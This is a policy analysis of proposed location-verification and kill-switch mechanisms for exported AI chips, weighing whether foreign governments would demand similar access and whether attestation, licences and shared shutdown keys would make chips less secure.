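If a chipmaker gives the US government a way to locate or disable its products, other governments may ask for the same. Apple made this prediction about the FBI's tool in 2016, and the UK's 2025 notice about iCloud showed that a friendly government could demand access even though Apple had refused the US government. The prediction holds for chips only if building the function shows foreign governments that it is possible, those governments have power over the vendor, and the vendor cannot serve one government while refusing the rest.

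### What building the function would prove

A US mandate for location verification would reveal almost nothing new. Nvidia already gives away software that estimates which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America, lawmakers said the technology existed when they introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A foreign government that wants location verification can already cite both.

For disablement, Nvidia currently has a good answer to any government that wants to use a kill switch, because it says its chips don't contain one. If Congress made Nvidia build one, the company would lose that answer, and a foreign government would not have to ask it to design anything. Apple could have kept the software the FBI wanted on its own premises, but the kill switch would be in every exported chip, including those already in the country making the demand.

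### Which governments have power over chip supply

The governments in this table could each put pressure on an AI chipmaker, though in very different ways.

| Government | Where its power comes from | What limits that power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It is home to Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, and it licenses their exports | Foreign customers may eventually buy elsewhere |
| Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts | Sites, electricity, permits and local staff | Operators can build in another country |
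| Taiwan | Factories that make most advanced AI chips | It relies on American military support |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Its memory makers need the sales |
| Netherlands and Japan | Machines and materials for chip factories | They are several steps away from the finished chip |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Very large orders, often through state-backed companies | They need American permission to receive the chips |
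| China | A huge market, and minerals the industry uses | It still needs more chips than it can make |

The United States has by far the most power over chips, and some of it extends to chips already abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence. The rule does not require any function on the chip.

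Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could each disrupt the world's production of AI chips. But threatening to do so would give them little control over Nvidia's products, because carrying out the threat would hurt their own largest companies. So far, these governments have mostly used export controls to support American policy. For example, the Dutch government restricts sales to China by ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

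A more practical worry is that if a chip receives its private attestation key during manufacture, a government with authority over the factory could demand a copy. The copy would let the government impersonate the chip in a location check, but not switch the chip off.

A host state can inspect a data centre or cut its power, but it may also have a lot to lose. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Bankers said in November that about half the financing deals for its planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A government in that position is unlikely to confront Nvidia or Washington over a signing key.

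A large buyer, such as a Gulf state ordering several hundred thousand chips, could ask for control over them as a term of the contract, but it would gain more from a promise that nobody else had control. It would have little leverage to get either while other customers are waiting for scarce chips.

### Could a vendor serve only Washington?

If Apple had helped the FBI, it would have struggled to justify refusing other governments. A chipmaker such as Nvidia would have a better excuse. American law already restricts where Nvidia can sell its best chips, and Congress could also forbid it to give foreign governments control over them. Nvidia could then refuse such demands because complying would be illegal.

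The US government would have good reason to pass such a law, since American cloud companies run data centres abroad and would not want another government to be able to disable their chips. Apple benefited from a similar American interest in 2025, when US officials objected to British access to Americans' data.

But this protects the vendor's customers only while the US government wants to protect them. The government could trade access for a host country's help against smugglers, or for something unrelated to chips. Nvidia's refusal would then do little to protect customers, because Nvidia would no longer be making the decision.

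### What Malaysia has asked for

There is little public evidence of governments other than the US asking for tracking or disablement in AI chips. The closest example is Malaysia, whose known requests are for records, not for functions on the chip.

*Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) describes efforts to follow the chips through the country after pressure from Washington. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). By November 2026, the government was considering a law to monitor how data centres use such chips. Companies planning data centres would have to disclose their operators, their locations, and how many GPUs they would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia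 weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

The United States then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related firms on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with the seven firms. But its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained to parliament on 1 December that his officials did not know who was importing the chips. He had proposed that Washington "give us a list", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

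In a sense, the demand has spread to another government, because American pressure to enforce the rules led Malaysia to ask for American data about customers. If every exported chip could report its location, Malaysia would naturally ask for the location records next. The United States would find it awkward to refuse, because Malaysia would want the records to enforce American rules.

Malaysia's request doesn't fit Apple's warning very well. Apple warned about governments using access for their own ends, but Malaysia wants the list for the same purpose as Washington. Malaysia also asked the US government for it, which suggests that Malaysia knows who makes the decisions. Its cooperation has limits, though. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing there.

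A government that demanded a way into AI chips could forbid the vendor to discuss the demand, as the UK did with Apple, so this record would not include secret demands.

### China has mostly kept chips out

A government that dislikes American control over a chip can ask for the same control or refuse to buy the chip. China's conduct since 2025 has been much closer to refusal.

When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. That is quite different from demanding access to the backdoor.

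A few months later, the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and that officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Most data centres in China have received some state money, so the guidance could apply widely, though the sources did not know whether it covered the whole country.

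China is also paying for an alternative. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in June 2026 officials were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres. Local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology.

The H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, was a better test of what China wanted because the Trump administration allowed sales to approved Chinese customers, leaving the main obstacle on the Chinese side. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s had accumulated in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. An earlier report by The Information suggested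 that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total and that it wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running finished models.

Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to China under its American approvals, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Before that, 600,000 of its chips waited at the border, which would have been a good opportunity for a government to ask for its own control over them. AsiaOne's account attributes the delay to reluctance to depend on American technology and mentions no such request.

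China behaved differently with Apple because it wanted data, which it could get once Apple moved the iCloud keys to China. With AI chips, its main concern seems to be a supply of computing power that the US government cannot interrupt. A Chinese key to a kill switch would not help, because the US could still use its own key.

This is weaker evidence about built-in controls than it may seem. China was already trying to replace American technology before Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, and American export controls had given it a strong reason to do so since 2022. It would probably be restricting Nvidia's chips even if nobody had proposed tracking them. The American proposals seem to have given its regulator a public justification for the restrictions, and perhaps some real worry.

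Refusal is also expensive. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in China in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. If refusal is hard for China, it is nearly impossible for a country with no chip industry, which can accept American control or try to bargain over it.

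### Why a switch could provoke more demands than a phone tool

The tool the FBI wanted would have given a government one person's messages and photos. A switch that shut down another country's data centres could stop its hospitals' software, its banks' fraud checks and some of its military planning at the same time. The government holding the switch might be able to change the other country's policy just by threatening to use it.

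The American rule of 16 November suggests how much power this control would give a government. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Within three days of the announcement, Tencent's president said that reduced access could delay a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said that the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

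The United States did all this with a rule that operators could have disobeyed. A working kill switch would also affect operators who disobeyed the rule. Other governments would have a much stronger motive to get such a switch than they had to unlock Farook's phone, and they would push vendors harder for it.

Governments also copy each other's controls when they have something to withhold. In October 2025, China announced export rules covering foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rules closely resembled American ones on foreign products made with American technology. China suspended them a month later after a deal with Washington, but it had shown that it was willing to use the American method against the United States.

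### Why the demands might not come

Host governments may have little reason to demand a remote off switch for chips, because they can already stop the chips in a data centre on their soil by cutting off its electricity. The FBI, by contrast, couldn't read Farook's phone even though it had the phone. Remote disablement is mainly useful to a government that cannot send anyone into the data centre.

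Few companies make advanced AI chips, and American ones dominate outside China. A few makers are easier to pressure than many, but the US government controls exports of American chips and can overrule a vendor that gives in to another government. Foreign buyers of these chips already face the possibility that Washington may forbid the sale.

Vendors enforce some of these controls themselves. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026). American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Other governments have had these examples to copy for some time, so an official location check would add only a little to the precedent.

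A location check reveals much less than an unlocked phone. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that timing a chip's replies can confirm where it is without sending any other data. That is a good answer to worries about a customer's files or models, but it is less reassuring for an army that wants to hide its data centre.

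These points are convincing about location verification but less so about disablement, because the US government's power over vendors is what would worry foreign customers. If other governments don't get a switch of their own, only the United States will be able to disable the chips.

### A host country that wants its own switch

If the United States required a kill switch in exported chips, a country with many data centres could ask Nvidia for the power to disable the chips within its borders, arguing that a foreign government already has that power.

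Nvidia cannot say that the function doesn't exist. The host country also has some leverage, because it can refuse permits for new sites. But it would gain little from having its own switch. Malaysia didn't need a function on the chip to tell operators to shun the Megaspeed firms, and it could presumably order a data centre to shut down in the same way.

The host government has no way to stop Washington from disabling the chips, and whether shared control would give it one depends on the design. If either government can shut a chip down by sending a command, the host is no safer than before, and customers have two governments to worry about. If the chip instead needs a licence that either government can renew, the host can keep its data centres running after Washington refuses to renew it. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would protect the host in much the same way.

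The United States would probably reject the two protective designs, since either would let a host government shelter smugglers. It might accept the design in which either government can stop a chip, but that design would do little for the host. The two governments would probably end up negotiating over when the United States may stop chips, and Nvidia would have little part in the talks. So a host government could plausibly demand control in this case, but it is not plausible that Nvidia would have to grant it.

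### A government that tracks its own companies

In another case, a government introduces location checks to catch smugglers and later uses them on domestic companies. This is closer to Cook's warning that the FBI would make further demands, because no second government is involved.

A location-verification requirement for exported chips could easily give US officials access to domestic customers' location records. A vendor would probably prefer to make one version of its chip, so chips sold at home could contain the function even if the law required it only for exports. Once the vendor or a contractor was collecting location records from domestic customers, officials could demand them with an ordinary subpoena. The Chip Security Act's exclusion for chips inside the United States would not stop a prosecutor from requesting records that a company already had.

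How easily another government could make the same demand depends on who keeps the records. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks based on timing, backed by physical inspections, would generate useful leads at a feasible cost, though it also finds significant shortcomings. It recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, and that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers.

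This makes sense for catching smugglers, who benefit when responsibility for a chip is unclear. It would also create a single list of who has how much computing power, which a tax office or police force could find useful. If companies kept their own records, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects under the bill, searching all of them would be slower but still possible.

A vendor can reduce the danger by storing less data. To enforce an export licence, the system could record only that a chip passed its check on a given day, without keeping the reply times that show roughly where it was. It could also delete old results.

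The harm depends a good deal on the country. A democratic government might use the list to enforce safety rules on large AI developers, which many people would welcome. A government that wanted to stop independent AI work could use it to decide whose computers to seize.

Location checks could also be extended to other uses. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that supported the idea early, suggested that regulators might one day lock down or throttle chips in restricted places. Location checks could not do this alone, but a later system could use them to identify which chips to stop. According to CPO Magazine, the 2025 bill also allowed further mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary approved. It was therefore reasonable to fear such an extension under that text, but less so under the 2026 version, which disclaims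 any requirement for kill switches.

### A treaty between rivals

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of very large AI models, and to let each other check the chips in their data centres. The system would be meant to give both governments access, so China having the same access as the United States would not be a flaw in it.

Governments could also share the checking fairly easily. Verifying a chip's signed report takes only the chip's public key, so ten governments could verify the same report without gaining control over the chip. Each would learn something about the other side's data centres, perhaps including their locations. Arms-control treaties already involve this kind of exposure. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on where they kept their long-range nuclear missiles.

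The power to disable chips would be far harder to share. If each side could switch off the other's chips, each would have a reason to act first in a crisis, before it lost its own computing. Rivals who wanted the treaty to make them safer would do better to leave that function out and respond to cheating in other ways.

The precedent argument therefore fails as an objection to checks agreed between the parties, but it still applies to countries that have not signed. American companies run data centres in places like Malaysia, and Chinese inspectors could not visit those without the host government's consent. The host might ask for the same reports in return. That could strengthen the treaty if the host joined and accepted its limits, but a host that received the reports without joining would learn about other countries' computing without revealing its own.

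The access could also outlast the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data, but both sides kept what they had already learned. Similarly, a government could still make a vendor use a chip function after the treaty it was built for had ended.

Even while a treaty lasts, the parties may want to check more than they first agreed to. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite regular inspections of its declared sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a new protocol that gave inspectors wider access, but it bound only the countries that agreed to it. An AI treaty could similarly require the parties' fresh consent before anyone changed what the chips report. This would be a safeguard only if no party or its chipmaker could change the firmware alone.

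## Whether attestation and disablement would make chips less secure

When Nvidia calls kill switches "a gift to hackers," it is making the target argument about AI chips. That argument's premises apply very differently to attestation and disablement, mainly because attestation only reports on a chip, while disablement stops it from working.

### What a thief could do with each key

The premises about exposure and theft both hold for the private keys that sign attestation reports. Each key is always exposed because it sits inside a chip in somebody's data centre, and a smuggler has an obvious reason to want one.

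The premise that the harm will spread to other devices is much weaker, because a stolen key lets the thief impersonate only the chip it came from. The thief could make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. More seriously, the thief could pass off an unprotected computer as a secure one and collect the patient records a hospital sends it, which would hurt people who have nothing to do with smuggling. But once the vendor discovers the theft, it can tell verifiers to reject that key, and every other chip keeps working.

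The vendor also has its own key, which it uses to certify that the chips' keys are genuine. Anyone who stole it could certify keys for any number of fake chips, and nobody could rely on the vendor's attestations until it issued new certificates. The real chips would still run, but some services might refuse to deal with them in the meantime, so a failure of attestation does more damage when more services require it.

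A key that signs shutdown commands is far more dangerous, because a thief could use it to stop every chip the commands can reach. A hospital that runs its diagnostic software in a cloud data centre would lose that software at the same time as a bank or phone network using the same data centre lost its own services. The medical scanners and air-traffic systems on Nvidia's list would be at risk only if the vendor put the shutdown function in all its products.

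On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers got into the network that Viasat used to manage its customers' satellite modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. So states do want to be able to switch off an enemy's equipment, and they will use a management system to do it. But the modems had no official kill switch, which supports the argument that adding one to chips would add little risk.

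The damage also depends on whether a chip stops when it receives a command or when its licence runs out. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a design based on licences and considers what would happen if somebody stole or destroyed the key that signs them. A thief could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the off-switch but leave honest customers' chips running. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently.

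| What goes wrong | What the attacker gains | Effect on honest customers' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of one chip's attestation key | False reports in that chip's name | They keep running |
| Theft of the vendor's certifying key | False reports from invented chips | They keep running, but their reports lose their value |
| Theft of a key for shutdown commands | Power to stop any chip the command reaches | They could all stop at once |
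| Theft of a licence key | Licences for smuggled chips | They keep running |
| Destruction of every copy of a licence key | A shutdown of every chip that needs a licence | They stop when their current licences run out |

### The owner as attacker

An iPhone's security protects its owner against anyone else who gets hold of the phone, which is what both Apple and its honest customers want. But a location check or off-switch on an AI chip has to work even if the chip's owner, who has physical access to it, wants it to fail.

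Ordinary attestation already involves some distrust of the person running the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the technology separates the cloud company that runs a chip from the vendor that secures it and the customer whose data it processes. This gives the customer some protection from the cloud company. But most cloud companies don't want to attack their customers and would lose a lot of business if they did, while a smuggler has a strong incentive to attack the chip.

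The FBI had one phone and could not risk destroying it, whereas a smuggler with 1,000 chips can ruin several in a laboratory and spend a year doing so. Petrie aims for a design that would withstand attacks by a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and, more ambitiously, by a state that has the chips and may have helped to design or manufacture them.

Apple's own engineer acknowledged that a secret in a chip might not stay secret. The FBI had described the UID, the number fused into an iPhone's processor, as unknowable. Apple had good commercial reasons to agree, but Erik Neuenschwander replied in his March 2016 statement, filed with Hanna, that although Apple designed the number not to be known, it was "certainly not impossible" for someone to determine it.

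This is a bigger problem for attestation than for licences. A chip has to contain a private key to sign reports, and an owner who extracts that key can forge them. A chip needs only the issuer's public key to check a licence, and that key can't be used to forge one, so the owner would have to alter the chip's circuits instead. Petrie would make that harder by spreading thousands of separate checks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential part of its work. Ten thousand checks, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would need to get past most of them without breaking the chip.

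*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, calls this the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch. It also stresses that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that older chips remain in use even longer.

If a chip's owner defeats attestation or disablement, the government loses its evidence or its control, but no other customer becomes less safe. The risk of defeat is therefore an objection to how useful these functions are, though people often confuse it with the claim that they make chips insecure. The two objections are connected because a vendor that hides a chip's workings from hostile owners also hides them from honest owners' security staff.

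### Forged attestations

Recent research shows that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed in *TEE.fail* that such a person could obtain the secret keys that Intel and AMD server processors use to protect data and prove that a machine is trustworthy. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could also use these keys to defeat the confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. One forged attestation report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for researchers working on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

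A second group, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, announced another attack on Intel's and AMD's protections in September 2026. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers could make a machine under an attacker's control pass as a trusted one, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker would need equipment costing less than $200, along with control of the server's software and brief access to the hardware, both of which the owner of a smuggled server already has.

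The manufacturers mostly replied that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Intel's Xeon server processors as affected, and says the research doesn't change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and rules out a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives that answer to a related finding.

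But AMD does sometimes address physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access, even though the company considered it out of scope too. A vendor can therefore do more than it has promised, at least where an update would help. According to the forum post, an update cannot repair the weakness in Intel's memory encryption.

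The companies' position is reasonable for the product they sell, because a hospital that rents computing from Microsoft can rely on Microsoft to secure the data center and vet the staff. But in export enforcement, the suspect may own the data center, so a protection that excludes physical attacks by the owner doesn't cover the most important case.

This research is limited evidence about location checks. The attacks were on the processors that run a server and did not show that anyone can copy the key inside an Nvidia GPU, so a location check that relied only on the GPU's key might survive them. Someone would still need to test whether an owner with time and money could copy that key, and proposals for AI attestation often leave this out. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to facts about large AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and sets physical attacks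 aside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that these mechanisms will work only if their components are secure against attack, which needs more research.

Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined a protocol for connecting to attested machines and found that an attacker could divert the connection to a different machine without the user noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the protocol focuses on whether the software is intact, and much less on which server is answering. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the two together, and none prevented the attack. This matters for location checks because a report from an unknown server can't be used to locate a particular chip.

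Vendors can make physical attacks harder when customers want it. In November 2026, Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building such protection into silicon. The chips belong to its Versal line, not the accelerators it sells for AI data centres, so the report is better evidence of what is possible than of the protection in chips that smugglers want.

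### Neuenschwander on trusted computing

The Verge reported, in *Apple's product security expert will testify on Tuesday in San Bernardino case*, that Neuenschwander had argued to the court that the FBI's order could endanger the Trusted Platform Module system, including systems at Tesla and Microsoft. A Trusted Platform Module is a small security chip that stores keys and helps a computer prove what software it started with, which is one of the older forms of attestation.

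His statement is more limited than that report suggests. It says that Apple was "by no means unique" in anchoring its security in hardware, that more than a billion devices had a Trusted Platform Module or something similar, and that Tesla and Microsoft relied on signed software. It mentions danger only to users of Apple devices. The wider warning is an inference, though an easy one, since a court that could make Apple sign software that removes a protection could presumably make Tesla or Microsoft do the same.

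Neuenschwander's statement supports attestation. He treated these hardware foundations as good security practice and quoted US government guidance that recommends using them to protect reports on a device's integrity. He objected to a government forcing a vendor to misuse its signature. For chips, that objection applies to an order to sign false firmware, which would leave nobody able to rely on the vendor's reports, but not to the reports themselves.

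Neuenschwander described systems that protect a device's owner, but a government could use the same systems to check up on the owner. Ross Anderson, who later worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, warned in the early 2000s that trusted computing would let large companies control what people did with their own PCs. An export rule based on attestation would give a government roughly the kind of control he feared companies would have. Supporters of such a rule may think this is justified to stop smugglers, but they can't cite Neuenschwander as having endorsed it.

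### How much risk a new function adds

Chipmakers already sign the firmware for their chips. Nvidia could already ship an update that disabled every chip it was installed on, and so could a thief with Nvidia's signing key. Supporters of chip security measures therefore say critics should count only the extra risk from a new function. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this case for location checks, which it says would extend the attestation chips already have and use the secure channels Nvidia already maintains.

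This is a good reply for attestation, which adds almost no risk because customers already have it. It is fairly good for location checks. Those would add a store of results that someone might steal, and software that accepts outside messages and could contain mistakes. But a mistake in the software need not give an intruder control of the chip, particularly if the operator keeps the software separate from the machines doing the work.

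The reply is much less convincing for a shutdown command. Operators decide when to install new firmware, and careful operators test it on a few machines first. A command meant to work against the operator's wishes has to bypass that decision, so it removes a defence that honest customers now have.

An accident in July 2024 shows why that defence matters. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update went out automatically, so customers could not test it first. They had given a vendor the power to stop their computers, though it was not called a kill switch. This supports the claim that such risks already exist, but it is hardly a reason to create more of them.

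A vendor would also use the key that signs licences far more often than the key that signs firmware, which it might need only a few times a year. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with a thousand checks each, and two licences a day for each check, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day. The vendor could not keep such a key in a vault between uses. Computers would have to use it constantly, and an intruder who got into those computers might be able to use the key without copying it.

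A stolen key would also be harder to replace. Vendors can often replace an ordinary software key by sending out an update. Petrie would fix the public keys permanently in the chip's circuits so that nobody could alter them. That protects the check against a dishonest owner, but the vendor could not replace a compromised key in chips it had already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage.

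Even if the new function worked perfectly, operators who suspect that the next update contains an off-switch may stop installing updates, and their chips would then miss fixes for ordinary security flaws. Vendors could reduce this risk by publishing what each update does, but operators who distrust the vendor may not believe the description.

### Leaving out the remote command

The simplest safeguard against theft of a shutdown key is to design the chip without one. Petrie relies on expiring licences because a shutdown command might never reach a smuggled chip, but they also remove the need for a shutdown key, the most dangerous key in the table above.

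Licences create a new weakness, because chips then need a steady supply of approvals. An attacker could stop data centres without forging anything, by destroying the issuer's keys or cutting off its network. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, making licences last for days, and planning to deliver them by satellite or on physical storage devices in an emergency.

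Backing up a licence key makes its destruction less likely but its theft more likely, since there are more copies to steal. Customers should want many backups, because their chips would keep running if the key were stolen but could stop if it were destroyed. A government that cares mostly about smuggling would prefer fewer. Customers and the government would probably disagree about licence length for the same reason.

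Long licences also offer less protection than they seem to. In Petrie's main design, a chip's remaining allowance falls to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the chip cannot reuse an old licence. If a storm cut off a data centre's power and internet connection, the chips could not restart until somebody delivered new licences, however long the old ones had left to run. A designer could make the chip store its allowance when the power is off, but that would give the owner another thing to tamper with.

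Another way to limit the damage is to slow chips down without stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. If the hardware could never go below half speed, a thief with the key could do much less harm to a hospital, but a smuggler could still run the chips at half speed. If the throttle could go to zero, a thief could use it as a kill switch.

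### Open designs

Publishing a chip's security design would let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden commands. Publication would have helped with Clipper, whose encryption method the government kept secret. Outsiders have trouble checking Nvidia's confidential computing system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) tried to work out how it operates and found that the closed technology, missing public specifications and complicated design all hindered a thorough check. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence software, but a customer who reads that code still has to trust the firmware and hardware underneath.

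Publishing a chip's design helps an owner who wants to attack it, since the design shows where to look. Good cryptography can remain secure because its security depends only on the key. Publication may weaken physical defences more. I expect most designers to accept this trade-off, though, because a state with the chips in its laboratory would eventually learn the design anyway.

A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the plans. If someone had altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Such a check could have helped Chinese buyers who wondered whether the H20 had a hidden switch, but it would probably miss a change to a few dozen chips meant for one customer.

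### Dividing control among several holders

A vendor could also divide control of a disablement or licence key so that no single person, company or government can use it alone. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that researchers have proposed requiring approval from several governments, but have not designed such a system in detail.

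Suppose there are five holders, any three of them can act together, and each has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. The 2 percent is only for illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three holders fail in the same year is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078

With the key divided, the chance of misuse is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single holder, so this seems to make misuse about 250 times less likely.

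The failures may well not be independent. All five holders might keep their keys in the same brand of secure hardware, or hire the same contractor to run it. An intelligence agency that wanted the key would go after all of them. If three of the holders were American companies, Congress could order all three to cooperate, which would have the same effect as a theft. Even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a flaw that exposes all five would raise the total risk to about 0.11 percent, almost 14 times the original figure. Adding more holders with the same equipment would barely reduce that risk.

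The calculation also assumes that the holders replace their keys every year, which prevents a thief from stealing keys one at a time and keeping them until there are enough to use. If nobody noticed a theft or replaced a key for ten years, each holder would have an 18 percent chance of being compromised in that time, and there would be a 4.6 percent chance that at least three were. With yearly replacement, the ten-year risk is less than 0.1 percent.

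Holders might also refuse to act, go bankrupt or disappear in a war. If three were lost, the rest could neither order chips to stop nor renew their licences. Chips that stop only on command would keep running, which is bad for enforcement but harmless to customers, while chips with expiring licences would all eventually stop. Requiring four approvals would cut the chance of misuse to about one in 1.3 million a year, but any two missing holders could then block renewal. If each holder has a 2 percent yearly chance of going missing, that would happen about once in 260 years. Requiring only two approvals would swap these odds, making misuse the more likely failure.

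Allied governments would also tend to withhold their keys together. If a treaty gave two of the five keys to the United States and an ally, two to China and a partner, and one to a neutral country, neither side could renew licences alone. In a dispute, the neutral country would decide whether the world's data centres kept running, and both sides would put it under enormous pressure.

Five governments could not review 2 billion licences a day by hand, so their computers would approve requests automatically, using agreed rules and probably the same records of who owns each chip and where it is. A smuggler who got a false entry into those records might receive valid approvals from all five governments without stealing a key.
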